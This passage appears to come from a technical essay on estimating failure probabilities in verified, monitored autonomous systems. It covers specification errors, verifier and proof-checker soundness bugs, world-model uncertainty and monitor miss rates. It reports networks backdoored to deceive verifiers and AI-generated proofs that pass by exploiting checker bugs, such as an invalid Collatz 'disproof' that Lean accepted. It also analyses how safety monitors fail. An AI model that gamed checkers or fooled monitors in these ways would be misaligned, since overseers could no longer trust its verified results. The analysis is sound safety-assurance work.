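Specifications can also be wrong in ways that no such check would catch. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 although its other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the pumps, but the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistake in how the requirements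 defined a healthy computer. A proof that the software met those requirements would not have kept the engines running.

Nobody seems to have measured how often safety specifications have faults of this kind. Counting them would require knowing what each specification should have required, and people often learn that only after an accident.

### The verified network and the deployed one

A correct proof of the right statement may still describe a slightly different system from the one deployed. With neural networks, the difference is often in the arithmetic. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

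*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks with hidden backdoors that depend on the order of operations or on numerical precision. All the verifiers handled the easiest network, and some handled a harder one. None caught the backdoor in the hardest ordering test or in the precision test. These networks were designed to deceive verifiers, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything similar. But a supplier might have a reason to build one, and a team relying on the verifier's theoretical guarantee would have no protection.

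One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried this with general-purpose software verifiers on 912 cases, allowing 900 seconds for each. It reports that 3% of the verdicts were incorrect, but that percentage includes runs that ended without an answer, which were the majority. The seven tools gave 970 definite answers, of which 213 (22%) were wrong.

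Only a false "safe" counts toward π, because a false "unsafe" leaves the team without a proof. Ten of the 256 "safe" verdicts (about 4%) were wrong, and all ten came from one tool. The benchmark isn't a random sample of real projects, so 4% is not an estimate of π. The result does suggest that verifying the deployed code can mean using less reliable tools, which would move some of the risk into π.

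### Bugs in the checkers

The specialised verifiers for neural networks do better, though it is hard to tell how much. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eight of the tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. These eight had between 1 and 955 such failures each, and an early prototype had the most. The winning tool solved 3,164 cases and had one such failure.

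The organisers generally don't know all the right answers, so the figure of one in three thousand may leave out some wrong verdicts. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false "safe" verdict therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, which is least likely in the hardest cases.

Cases with known answers avoid this problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set in which every case contained a violation, often one that standard search methods would struggle to find. Any "safe" verdict there probably meant a bug. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead built 225 provably safe cases. Several of the five verifiers they tested wrongly reported violations, largely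 because of rounding tolerances. Because provably safe cases cannot expose a false "safe" verdict, they also built provably unsafe ones, and found that a popular verifier mishandled conditions containing "or" and passed networks it should have rejected. The developers have since fixed this bug.

The solvers that such tools rely on have the same problem. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier.

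Proof checkers have a much smaller trusted part, but they too have bugs. The worst kind lets someone prove a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for at least five such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that the first was found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a second, which worked even against the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists three more, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

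How much this should raise π depends on who wrote the proof. *Lean 4.34.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that all three of the August bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they do not threaten people who check only their own work. One of them involved overflowing a 32-bit counter on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which an engineer proving that a robot avoids shelves would not do by accident.

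### When an AI writes the proof

An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof can end up finding a bug in the checker instead of a valid proof. Kang and Kim argue that the source of a proof makes no difference, because the checker settles with certainty whether each candidate is valid. That is true only if the checker has no bugs.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The proof contained an invalid expression in a place Lean didn't check, and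 the expression was one that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Using two checkers is still a good idea. Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument because both must then fail before the conclusion loses its support. If each checker passed one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures were independent, only one in a million would pass both. But checkers share designs and sometimes code. Nanoda had one of the three August bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the bug behind the Collatz proof because its developers had ported that code from Lean. Multiplying the two rates would therefore give far too low a figure, especially if the proof's author can study both programs.

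Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault in a function that cuts up text. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. AI may also reduce π in this way, because the models that can exploit these bugs are finding them for the developers, who then fix them, often within days.

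AI has done less to prevent wrong specifications, and may be making the problem worse by producing so many theorems. Kang and Kim describe a catalogue of about 720 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean versions. The catalogue of Lean versions listed its review status as unchecked. A kernel can check thousands of proofs overnight, but someone still has to read each theorem and decide whether it states what was intended.

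### Putting a number on π

The best-known figures are Rushby's. Littlewood and Rushby call software "possibly perfect" if it may never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. They cite earlier work suggesting that a probability of imperfection between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand is credible for thoroughly verified software. This probability covers mistakes in the specification, because they define perfection as the absence of critical failures rather than conformity to the specification.

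The range is based on expert judgement. Assessors are supposed to consider how much of the system the analysis covered, how complicated the design is, and how far they trust the formalisation and the tools. Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting the number as the fraction of imperfect programs among all those the same development process might have produced. They argue that the good record of certified aircraft software supports low values, but they admit that there is "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection", and they use one in a hundred in their own example.

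The delivery robot's π of 0.0001 is therefore at the optimistic end of the range. With a harmless fallback, a perfect monitor would cut the bound from 0.0102 to 0.0002 at that value, but only from 0.0201 to 0.0101 if π were 0.01. A team should find out which case it is closer to before paying for a better monitor.

A team can really measure only the tool's contribution to π. It could generate cases known to be unsafe and count how many the verifier passes. By the 3/n rule, showing that the verifier passes fewer than one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 such cases without an error. A computer can generate that many, though they would have to resemble the team's own problem. The gap between the verified and deployed versions is harder to quantify, but engineers can narrow it by verifying the code that ships at the precision it uses. The only check on the specification is review by people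 who understand the robot, and there is no good way to turn their confidence into a probability.

Without a strong argument for a lower figure, 0.01 seems a sensible estimate of the probability that the first proof for a new kind of system is wrong. Even for mature systems, assessors in Britain often apply a claim limit, which means they accept no claimed probability of failure below about one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand, whatever the analysis shows. Under such a limit, proving a β of one in a billion would earn a team no more credit than proving one in a hundred thousand.

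## How likely the world model is to be wrong

The probability of model failure, p, multiplies three terms of the bound: misses, late alarms, and harm under the fallback after a true alarm. If the true p is ten times the estimate, all three are ten times too small. A model can be wrong from the start or become wrong during a mission. These cases exclude each other, so

$$p = p_{\text{start}} + p_{\text{change}}$$

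Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes a certain grip on the corridor floor. If the floor is already more slippery than that when the robot arrives, the failure counts toward p_start. If someone spills a drink at noon, it counts toward p_change. In the running example, p = 0.01, which might be split equally between the two.

Estimating p_start and p_change requires different evidence. A slippery floor is slippery on every mission, so a thousand missions in one building test p_start only once, and testing it a thousand times would take a thousand buildings. The same missions count as a thousand tests of p_change if the spills are unrelated. An error present from the start can also be corrected, whereas spills will keep happening. If the monitor can detect the slippery floor, it will probably raise the alarm within the first few missions, and the team can then correct the model.

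### Track records and expert opinion

A new robot lacks the decades of fault records that satellite navigation has, but its makers may have a record with earlier world models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its uses, and we began with no idea of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a team's last 20 world models were all correct, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. Getting p_start down to 0.005 this way would take 198 successes with no failures. The rule assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

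Experts can estimate the probability of failure when records are lacking. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 specialists to judge how often a nuclear safety function would fail when needed. Three had strong doubts and gave very high failure rates. The group was about 90% confident that the function would fail less than once in a hundred demands, but its judgements implied an average failure probability of about one in a hundred.

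This happens because the true value of a small probability can't be below zero but can be far above the best guess. In one of their models, an expert considers 0.003 the most likely value but is unsure enough that the average is 0.01. The bound uses the average, so an expert who says "probably about 0.003" has not yet given a usable p.

### A model with its uncertainty built in

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) estimates something close to p_start from data. Its method is for systems that rely on a neural network to work out where things are.

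They first divide the system's possible states into tiles. They place the system in each tile many times and count how often the network makes an error of each size. They then put a confidence interval around each frequency, because the sample is limited. This produces an *interval Markov decision process*, a model in which each step has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. The ranges are meant to contain all the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α.

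Next, a model checker computes β, the highest probability of failure for any combination of probabilities within the ranges. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − α, that the system fails with probability at most β in the environment that supplied the data.

The last step checks whether the model still fits when the system moves to a new environment. Peper and colleagues record more runs there. For each tile, they start from a uniform prior over the error frequencies, equivalent to having already seen one error of every size, and update it with the new counts. They then draw many sets of frequencies from the posterior. The share of draws that fall inside the original ranges is the probability, 1 − γ, that the model covers this tile in the new environment.

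### Two case studies

In the first study, a simulated agent must get within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without touching a barrier. It knows its own position but sees the waypoint through noise. The model had 576 tiles with 200 observations each. At α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 for the farthest starting point to 0.84 for the nearest.

To validate their method, Peper and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs in each of several environments. In four datasets from the original environment, every run succeeded and 1 − γ lay between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large bias in the noise, the success rate fell from 51% to 2.5% as the bias grew, and 1 − γ was zero every time. The method therefore separated the two groups perfectly. But the researchers left out environments with smaller biases because they could not tell whether these were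 inside the model, and those are the cases where a team would most need help.

The second study used the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. With 1,008 tiles and 100 observations per tile, the model checker guaranteed a success probability of 0.9991 from two starting states. In both, the car was well on its way to the goal and moving at or near its top speed, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle the harder part of the climb.

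In both studies, a smaller α widened the ranges, which made the model more likely to cover a new environment but also raised β, because the model checker had more bad combinations to choose from. β also depends heavily on details of the setup. In a separate test of tile sizes, the waypoint model reached a success probability of 0.9998 with the same α and the same tiles that gave 0.69 to 0.84 in the main results.

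### What the median leaves out

The validation step produces a value of 1 − γ for each tile, but the theorem needs one value for the whole system. Peper and colleagues call the minimum over all tiles the conservative choice and say their theorem covers their most conservative method. In practice they use the median, because a few tiles with little data would lower the minimum.

A median of 0.78 means that half the tiles have a value of at least 0.78. The other half could include every tile next to a barrier. The median works well as a score for detecting a changed environment, but the theorem does not apply to it.

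Even the minimum is too high, because the system is inside the model only if every tile is, and the probability of that can be far below the smallest single value. The method updates each tile separately, so the probabilities multiply. If all 576 tiles had a value of 0.78, the product would be about 10⁻⁶². For a joint probability of 0.99, each tile would need a γ of about 0.000017. The confidence level 1 − α has a similar weakness, because the algorithm corrects for the number of error sizes within a tile but not for the number of tiles.

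### From a nested guarantee to a term in the sum

The statement "with confidence 1 − γ, harm has probability at most β" contains one probability inside another. The bound adds up probabilities of events such as collisions, so we first have to combine the two into a single probability.

This is easy if γ is a posterior probability, meaning a degree of belief given the data in hand. Let θ be the unknown probability of harm per mission in the new environment. Then θ is at most β with probability at least 1 − γ, and otherwise it is at most 1. Averaging over both cases gives

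$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{data}) = E[\theta\mid\text{data}] \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\beta + \gamma \;\le\; \beta+\gamma$$

Bloomfield and colleagues derived the same formula for expert claims and found that it requires very high confidence. An expert who believes the failure probability is at most one in ten thousand must be 99.91% confident in that belief to justify a figure of one in a thousand. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies the formula to airliners. If 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but 10% have a probability of 10⁻², a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 10⁻³.

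The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how people do this informally. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that the software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in ten thousand demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators accepted one in a thousand. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that the weaker figure was cautious enough to be treated as true. By the formula, this reasoning requires 99.91% confidence in the original figure, and nobody had stated how confident they were.

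The sum can fail as a bound if γ is a frequentist confidence level, which describes how often a procedure goes wrong over many datasets. Suppose a validation test wrongly passes an unsuitable environment 5% of the time and always passes a suitable one. Suppose also that operators want to use the robot in 1,000 environments, of which 900 are unsuitable. The test passes 45 of these along with the 100 suitable ones, so 31% of the environments that pass are unsuitable. A team whose environment has just passed should therefore use 0.31 for γ, not the 0.05 implied by the test's confidence level. Before any testing, the 5% figure correctly bounds the chance that an environment is unsuitable and also passes, which here is 45 in 1,000, but it does not apply to a particular dataset once the result is known.

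In Peper and colleagues' method, α is a frequentist level and γ is a posterior probability. However, their theorem for new environments takes its outer probability over validation datasets, which treats γ as frequentist too. Reading γ as a posterior probability is what makes β + γ a valid bound, provided the uniform prior is acceptable and γ covers all tiles jointly. The bound then doesn't include α, because β is a property of the finished model and γ measures whether the new environment fits that model.

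Even if the median replaces the joint value, the sum is a very loose bound. The model checker's lowest success probability in the validation experiment was 0.58, so β was about 0.42. Adding the best γ, 0.22, gives a bound on failure of 0.64, although the system never failed in the recorded runs. If the system also has a monitor, γ goes into p_start instead and is multiplied by the monitor's miss rate. The robot's p would then be at least 0.22 rather than 0.01.

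### How far testing can go

A team could instead run the robot, count model failures and apply the 3/n rule mentioned earlier. The rule comes from the chance that n independent missions all pass without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 300 clean missions that support p = 0.01 would take about 830 hours, or five weeks of continuous running. Supporting p = 0.0001 would take 30,000 clean missions, which is nine and a half years for one robot or just under a year for ten. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting p = 0.01 would then take eight weeks instead of five.

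Estimating p also requires detecting the model's failures. If the team relies on its assumption monitor to count them, it leaves out the failures the monitor misses and underestimates p.

A posterior average can go directly into the sum, unlike the frequentist bound from the 3/n rule. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability of failure in the next mission after 300 clean ones is 1/302, or about 0.0033. Littlewood and Strigini reach nearly the same figure by treating time as continuous. After t₀ hours without failure, an observer who began with no knowledge of the failure rate should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After 830 clean hours, the probability of another 830 is therefore 1/2. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the same probability to another billion.

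Rates that low are real requirements in aviation. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure on average. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs does not help much. For one program the paper examines, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before the trend line reached the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a slow system that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years.

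In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment then matter more than the number of tests. Measuring p this way has a further problem because a simulator is itself a world model. Comparing it with the robot's model can show where the two differ, but if both assume a dry floor, even a billion simulated missions will not reveal that the real floor is wet.

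### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 0.0033 figure depends on the uniform prior, which assigns a 50% chance that the model fails in more than half of all missions. No competent team believes that about its own model. But few people can write down a full prior that expresses what they believe, and critics can reasonably ask how they chose it.

In Bishop and colleagues' *conservative Bayesian inference*, the expert states only one belief, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. Many priors are consistent with it, and the method uses whichever gives the highest probability of failure. Before any testing, the worst prior assigns the remaining 1% to certain failure, which gives the same bound as the nested guarantee, β + γ − βγ. A test without failures rules out certain failure, so the worst prior then assigns that 1% to an intermediate failure probability, high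 enough to raise the overall probability of failure but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the tests.

| Clean trials | Failure probability, 90% prior confidence | Failure probability, 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

Suppose the robot's team is 90% confident that p is at most 0.005. The worst-case probability that the model fails in the next mission is 0.1045 before testing and about 0.0087 after ten clean missions. Under the 3/n rule, it would take 300 missions to reach a similar level. Most of the difference comes from the prior. If the team were only 50% confident, the probability after the same ten missions would be about 0.031. The method makes this prior confidence explicit, but the team still has to justify it.

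Strigini suggests lowering the starting figure with a backup claim. If the team could show that p is at most 0.1 even if its main claim is wrong, the figure before testing would fall from 0.1045 to 0.0145. Safety analyses often contain unused material that could support such claims.

No amount of failure-free testing can take the result below the value in the expert's original statement unless the expert also gives some probability to the system being perfect. That may be reasonable for a short program, but a physical model is almost never exactly right. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system that acts twice a year for 50 years would need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ for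 a 99% chance of a lifetime without failure. Quasi-perfection also avoids a problem in their earlier work, where in the worst case even endless failure-free tests do not raise confidence in perfection, because a tiny failure rate explains them equally well.

The worst prior for the next mission is not the worst for the next hundred, so a team can't get a cautious figure for a hundred missions by raising the figure for one to the hundredth power. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of future trials, including cases where some failures have already occurred. They also warn that small departures from independence between trials can change the results significantly. For example, if a leaking roof kept the robot's floor wet for a week at a time, ten missions without a failure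 in a dry week would be closer to one trial than to ten.

### Failures that nobody has imagined

Testing counts failures whatever their cause. If the corridor holds a danger that nobody has thought of, and it can cause a failure on any mission, then 300 missions without a failure limit its probability just as they do for known dangers. They don't limit the probability of failure from a cause that has not yet begun to operate.

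Suppose there is a 1% chance that next year's refurbishment will add glass doors that the robot's sensors can't see. This year's missions are equally likely to succeed whether or not the doors are coming, so by Bayes' theorem the probability stays at 1% however many missions succeed. If nobody on the team has thought of glass doors, the calculation implicitly gives them a probability of zero.

All the estimates of p above therefore assume that future missions will resemble past ones. Li and colleagues cite this assumption, "no distribution shift", as an example of what links a proof to a deployed system, and note that statistical tests can show it to be false. But a test can detect a shift only after it has begun, and only if it measures what has shifted. Peper and colleagues, for example, treat the system's dynamics as known and check only the errors of the vision system. A wet road that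 left the camera images unchanged would also leave γ unchanged, even though the car could no longer brake as the model predicts.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong assessments made before operation can be. Strigini (2023) proposes studying the history of such assessments to learn how far to trust each kind of claim, starting with mature fields such as aviation and nuclear power. This seems the most promising approach, because it could estimate how often surprises occur without anyone having to predict them. It still assumes that new systems will surprise people about as often as old ones did, and a new kind of robot may have no comparable predecessors.

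### Whether to use such numbers at all

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers need failure probabilities to show that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ashmore thinks such estimates are possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini go further and hold that doubt about a safety claim is naturally a matter of probability. They count it as a benefit of the method if the calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence before deployment.

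Others reject the numbers. Ladkin (2005) argues that claims of ultra-low failure rates cannot be demonstrated and that it would be best "simply to give them up". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods had not earned confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe practitioners they respect who think that estimating probabilities for design faults wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that their 1993 argument is cited by some to defend certifying aircraft software without any such probability.

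The objections are strongest against figures like one in a billion. A monitored system can tolerate a much larger p, because the bound multiplies p by the chance that the monitor fails to help. Five weeks of clean missions would be reasonable evidence for a p_change of 0.01 if conditions stay the same. A p_start of 0.005 has much less support. A team with 20 successful models behind it can justify about 0.045, which would raise the robot's total p from 0.01 to 0.05 and make every term containing p five times as large.

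## How likely the monitor is to miss a wrong model

Multiplying p by a miss rate gives the probability of an undetected failure only if the miss rate describes the failures that actually occur.

Suppose the delivery robot's model can fail in two ways, and the monitor is much better at detecting one of them.

| Cause | Probability per mission | Miss rate | Probability of an undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
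| Trolley faster than the model allows | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| Wet floor | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Either | 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.00089 |

The team now corrects the model to allow for faster trolleys, and p falls to 0.001. Multiplying this by the old miss rate of 0.089 gives 0.000089, but the true figure is 0.0008, nine times as high, because the remaining failures are ones the monitor usually misses. This is likely to happen in any project where engineers use alarms to find out what to fix.

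Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found in a driving simulator that a monitor can prevent a smaller share of a neural network's crashes after the network has learned to drive better. They saved five versions of the network during training and tested each on 2,400 trips. They then replayed the trips with a safety monitor, a conventional program that detected obstacles with a laser scanner and braked. In normal traffic without the monitor, the second version crashed 0.5 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. The monitor could prevent 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's, so with the monitor on, the fifth version crashed slightly more often than the second.

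With the monitor on, the fifth version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over four levels of traffic. Combining the fifth version's own crash rate with the monitor's record on the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was far too unsafe for the numbers to apply to real cars, and they offer the result as proof that the effect exists.

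### A monitor that may be perfect

Multiplication is safe in one case, which comes from work on pairs of programs where either program can prevent an accident. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe an informal practice of estimating each program's failure probability cautiously and multiplying the two. This can understate the probability that both fail, because some inputs are hard for both programs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on one in a thousand inputs, so multiplication predicts that both fail on one in a million. Even if their failures on hard inputs are independent, both actually fail on one in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as predicted.

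Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely one of the programs is to be imperfect, meaning that it has at least one design fault. Their idea came from Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and presumably fails sometimes. They ask the question about the backup because it is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

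Let P_A be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and P_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; P(\text{main system fails and backup is imperfect}) \;=\; P_A \times P_B$$

The inequality holds because a perfect backup never fails, and Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect one fails whenever the main system does, which is the worst case. The equality holds because the backup's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so a demand hard enough to defeat the main system can't change it.

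This independence applies once P_A and P_B are known. Assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may be linked. If the main system fails a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the backup less as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some shared cause defeats both systems:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

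Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for P_A and 0.01 for P_B, which gives a total of about 0.00002. Shared causes (C) account for half of that. If the team reduced both P_A and P_B to 0.0001, their product would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only halve. Littlewood and Rushby think C itself could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, but they use the higher figure so that it also covers any link between the assessors' estimates.

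They also describe a method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that needs no C. An assessor who is 95% confident that P_A is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that P_B is below 0.0001, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. However, a risk sum needs the average failure probability, which could be about 0.05, the smaller of the two doubts, if both claims could be wrong together.

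Zhao and colleagues get the same 0.05 in an example with 95% confidence in each claim. The figure drops to about 0.000005 if the assessor can also rule out a P_A above 0.001 and a P_B above 0.1. As with the backup claims for p, a weak claim that is certain can be more useful than a strong claim that is only likely.

### Shared causes in a monitored system

For a system that runs continuously under a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby replace the probability P_A with a failure rate F_A. Their bound on the rate of undetected failures is

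$$M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

Here P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning it sometimes stays silent when it should raise an alarm. M_1 is the rate of failures caused by anything the system and its monitor share, such as a sensor. They consider 0.001 plausible for P_B1 if the monitor is simple and checks properties taken directly from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. They also believe good design can make M_1 small.

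For one mission of the delivery robot, F_A corresponds to p. With p = 0.01 and a more cautious P_B1 of 0.01, p × P_B1 is 0.0001. But the robot and its monitor might use the same depth camera. If a camera fault makes the model wrong and also stops the monitor from raising an alarm in one mission out of 2,000, M_1 is 0.0005, five times the product.

For systems that learn, keeping M_1 small may be harder than Littlewood and Rushby expected. The monitors in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) take the same inputs as the components they check. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that when one learned system both predicts the future and evaluates options, shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together. Separate sensors help but are not enough. Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor its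 own laser scanner, and the monitor still performed worse as the driver improved.

### Monitors that miss by design

The possibly perfect monitor must be one that could, in principle, never miss a wrong model. A check that no obstacle exceeds a speed of 0.2 might qualify, but a statistical monitor cannot.

According to the model, the sensor drops one reading in a thousand. A simple monitor counts the dropouts in each block of 1,000 observations and raises the alarm if there are at least six. While the model holds, it raises a false alarm in about 0.06% of blocks, and so in about 6% of missions. If the dropout rate rises tenfold, the monitor has a 7% chance of missing the change in the first full block. If the rate only doubles, that chance is 98%. Because it can miss a change, the monitor is certainly imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, even though its program has no bug. P_B1 is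 therefore 1, and the monitor does not lower their bound.

They also acknowledge that a monitor can check a property flawlessly even though the property is a poor indicator of danger, as happened on an American Airlines flight in 1997. How well the property indicates danger varies from one situation to the next, so they treat it as a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

Zhao and colleagues' quasi-perfection looks like a way out, since it allows the backup a small failure probability ε. Their bound becomes

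$$\varepsilon\,(1-P_B) + P_A\,P_B$$

where P_B is now the probability that the backup is not even quasi-perfect. But P_A does not multiply ε, because the rare demands that defeat the backup may be exactly those that defeat the main system. For an assumption monitor, this makes the formula circular. The monitor can miss only when the model has failed, so ε would be the fraction of missions with an undetected failure, which is what we are trying to find.

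If the monitor misses each kind of failure at most a fraction m of the time, the probability of an undetected failure is still at most p × m, whatever the mix of failures. The dropout counter has such a guarantee for any rise to at least one dropout in a hundred, because larger rises are easier to detect. The guarantee does not cover smaller rises or failures that do not affect dropouts.

The claim of possible perfection can also survive in a reduced form, as a claim that the monitor's code correctly computes what its designers intended. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of this part of the system, since it may make the behaviour impossible to verify. Putting the pieces together gives

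$$P(\text{failure and no alarm in time}) \;\le\; M_1 + p\,(P_{B1} + m) + p_{\text{out}}$$

where P_B1 now refers only to the code, and p_out is the probability that the model fails in a way the guarantee does not cover and the monitor misses it. A team that knows nothing about such failures has to count them all as missed.

### Measuring the miss rate

The usual way to estimate m is to cause faults on purpose and count how many the monitor misses. By the 3/n rule, 300 faults without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1%. If p = 0.01, p × m is then at most 0.0001, which equals the residual risk β. A team that can justify only p = 0.05 needs a miss rate of at most 0.2% for the same result, which takes 1,500 faults without a miss.

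The counting takes some care because a monitor that brakes unnecessarily early in a test run may keep the car from reaching the situation in which it would have crashed. Terrosi and colleagues therefore first recorded each run without the monitor. They then replayed it, let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and counted earlier alarms as false.

The larger problem is that engineers inject the faults they can imagine, usually ones large enough to matter. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors* even trains its monitors on deliberately degraded data, and such a monitor will presumably do best on those kinds of degradation. A fairer test would use kinds held back from tuning, such as snow for a monitor tuned on rain, glare and dust.

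In such a test, a thousand snowy runs count as only one example of how the monitor performs in new conditions. If it detects all of ten kinds of condition held back in turn, the rule of succession that we applied to a team's past models gives a 1 in 12 chance that it misses the next kind. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 98 kinds, all detected, and they would have to be typical of what the robot will meet.

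### Monitors that report a confidence

Some assumptions are impossible to check directly. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle's safety proof assumes, among other things, that the error in its estimated distance to an obstacle is bounded. The vehicle can't check this without knowing the true distance, so they propose monitors that output a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds. They also warn that violations tend to occur together. For example, murky water can make the same detector miss obstacles, report ones that are not there and misjudge distances.

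Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, develop the mathematics. A monitor is well calibrated if the assumption holds on 90% of the occasions when the monitor outputs 0.9, and likewise for every other value. For safety, only overconfidence matters, so they define the *conservative calibration error* as

$$\text{CCE} = \max_c \big[\,c - P(\text{assumption holds} \mid \text{confidence} = c)\,\big]$$

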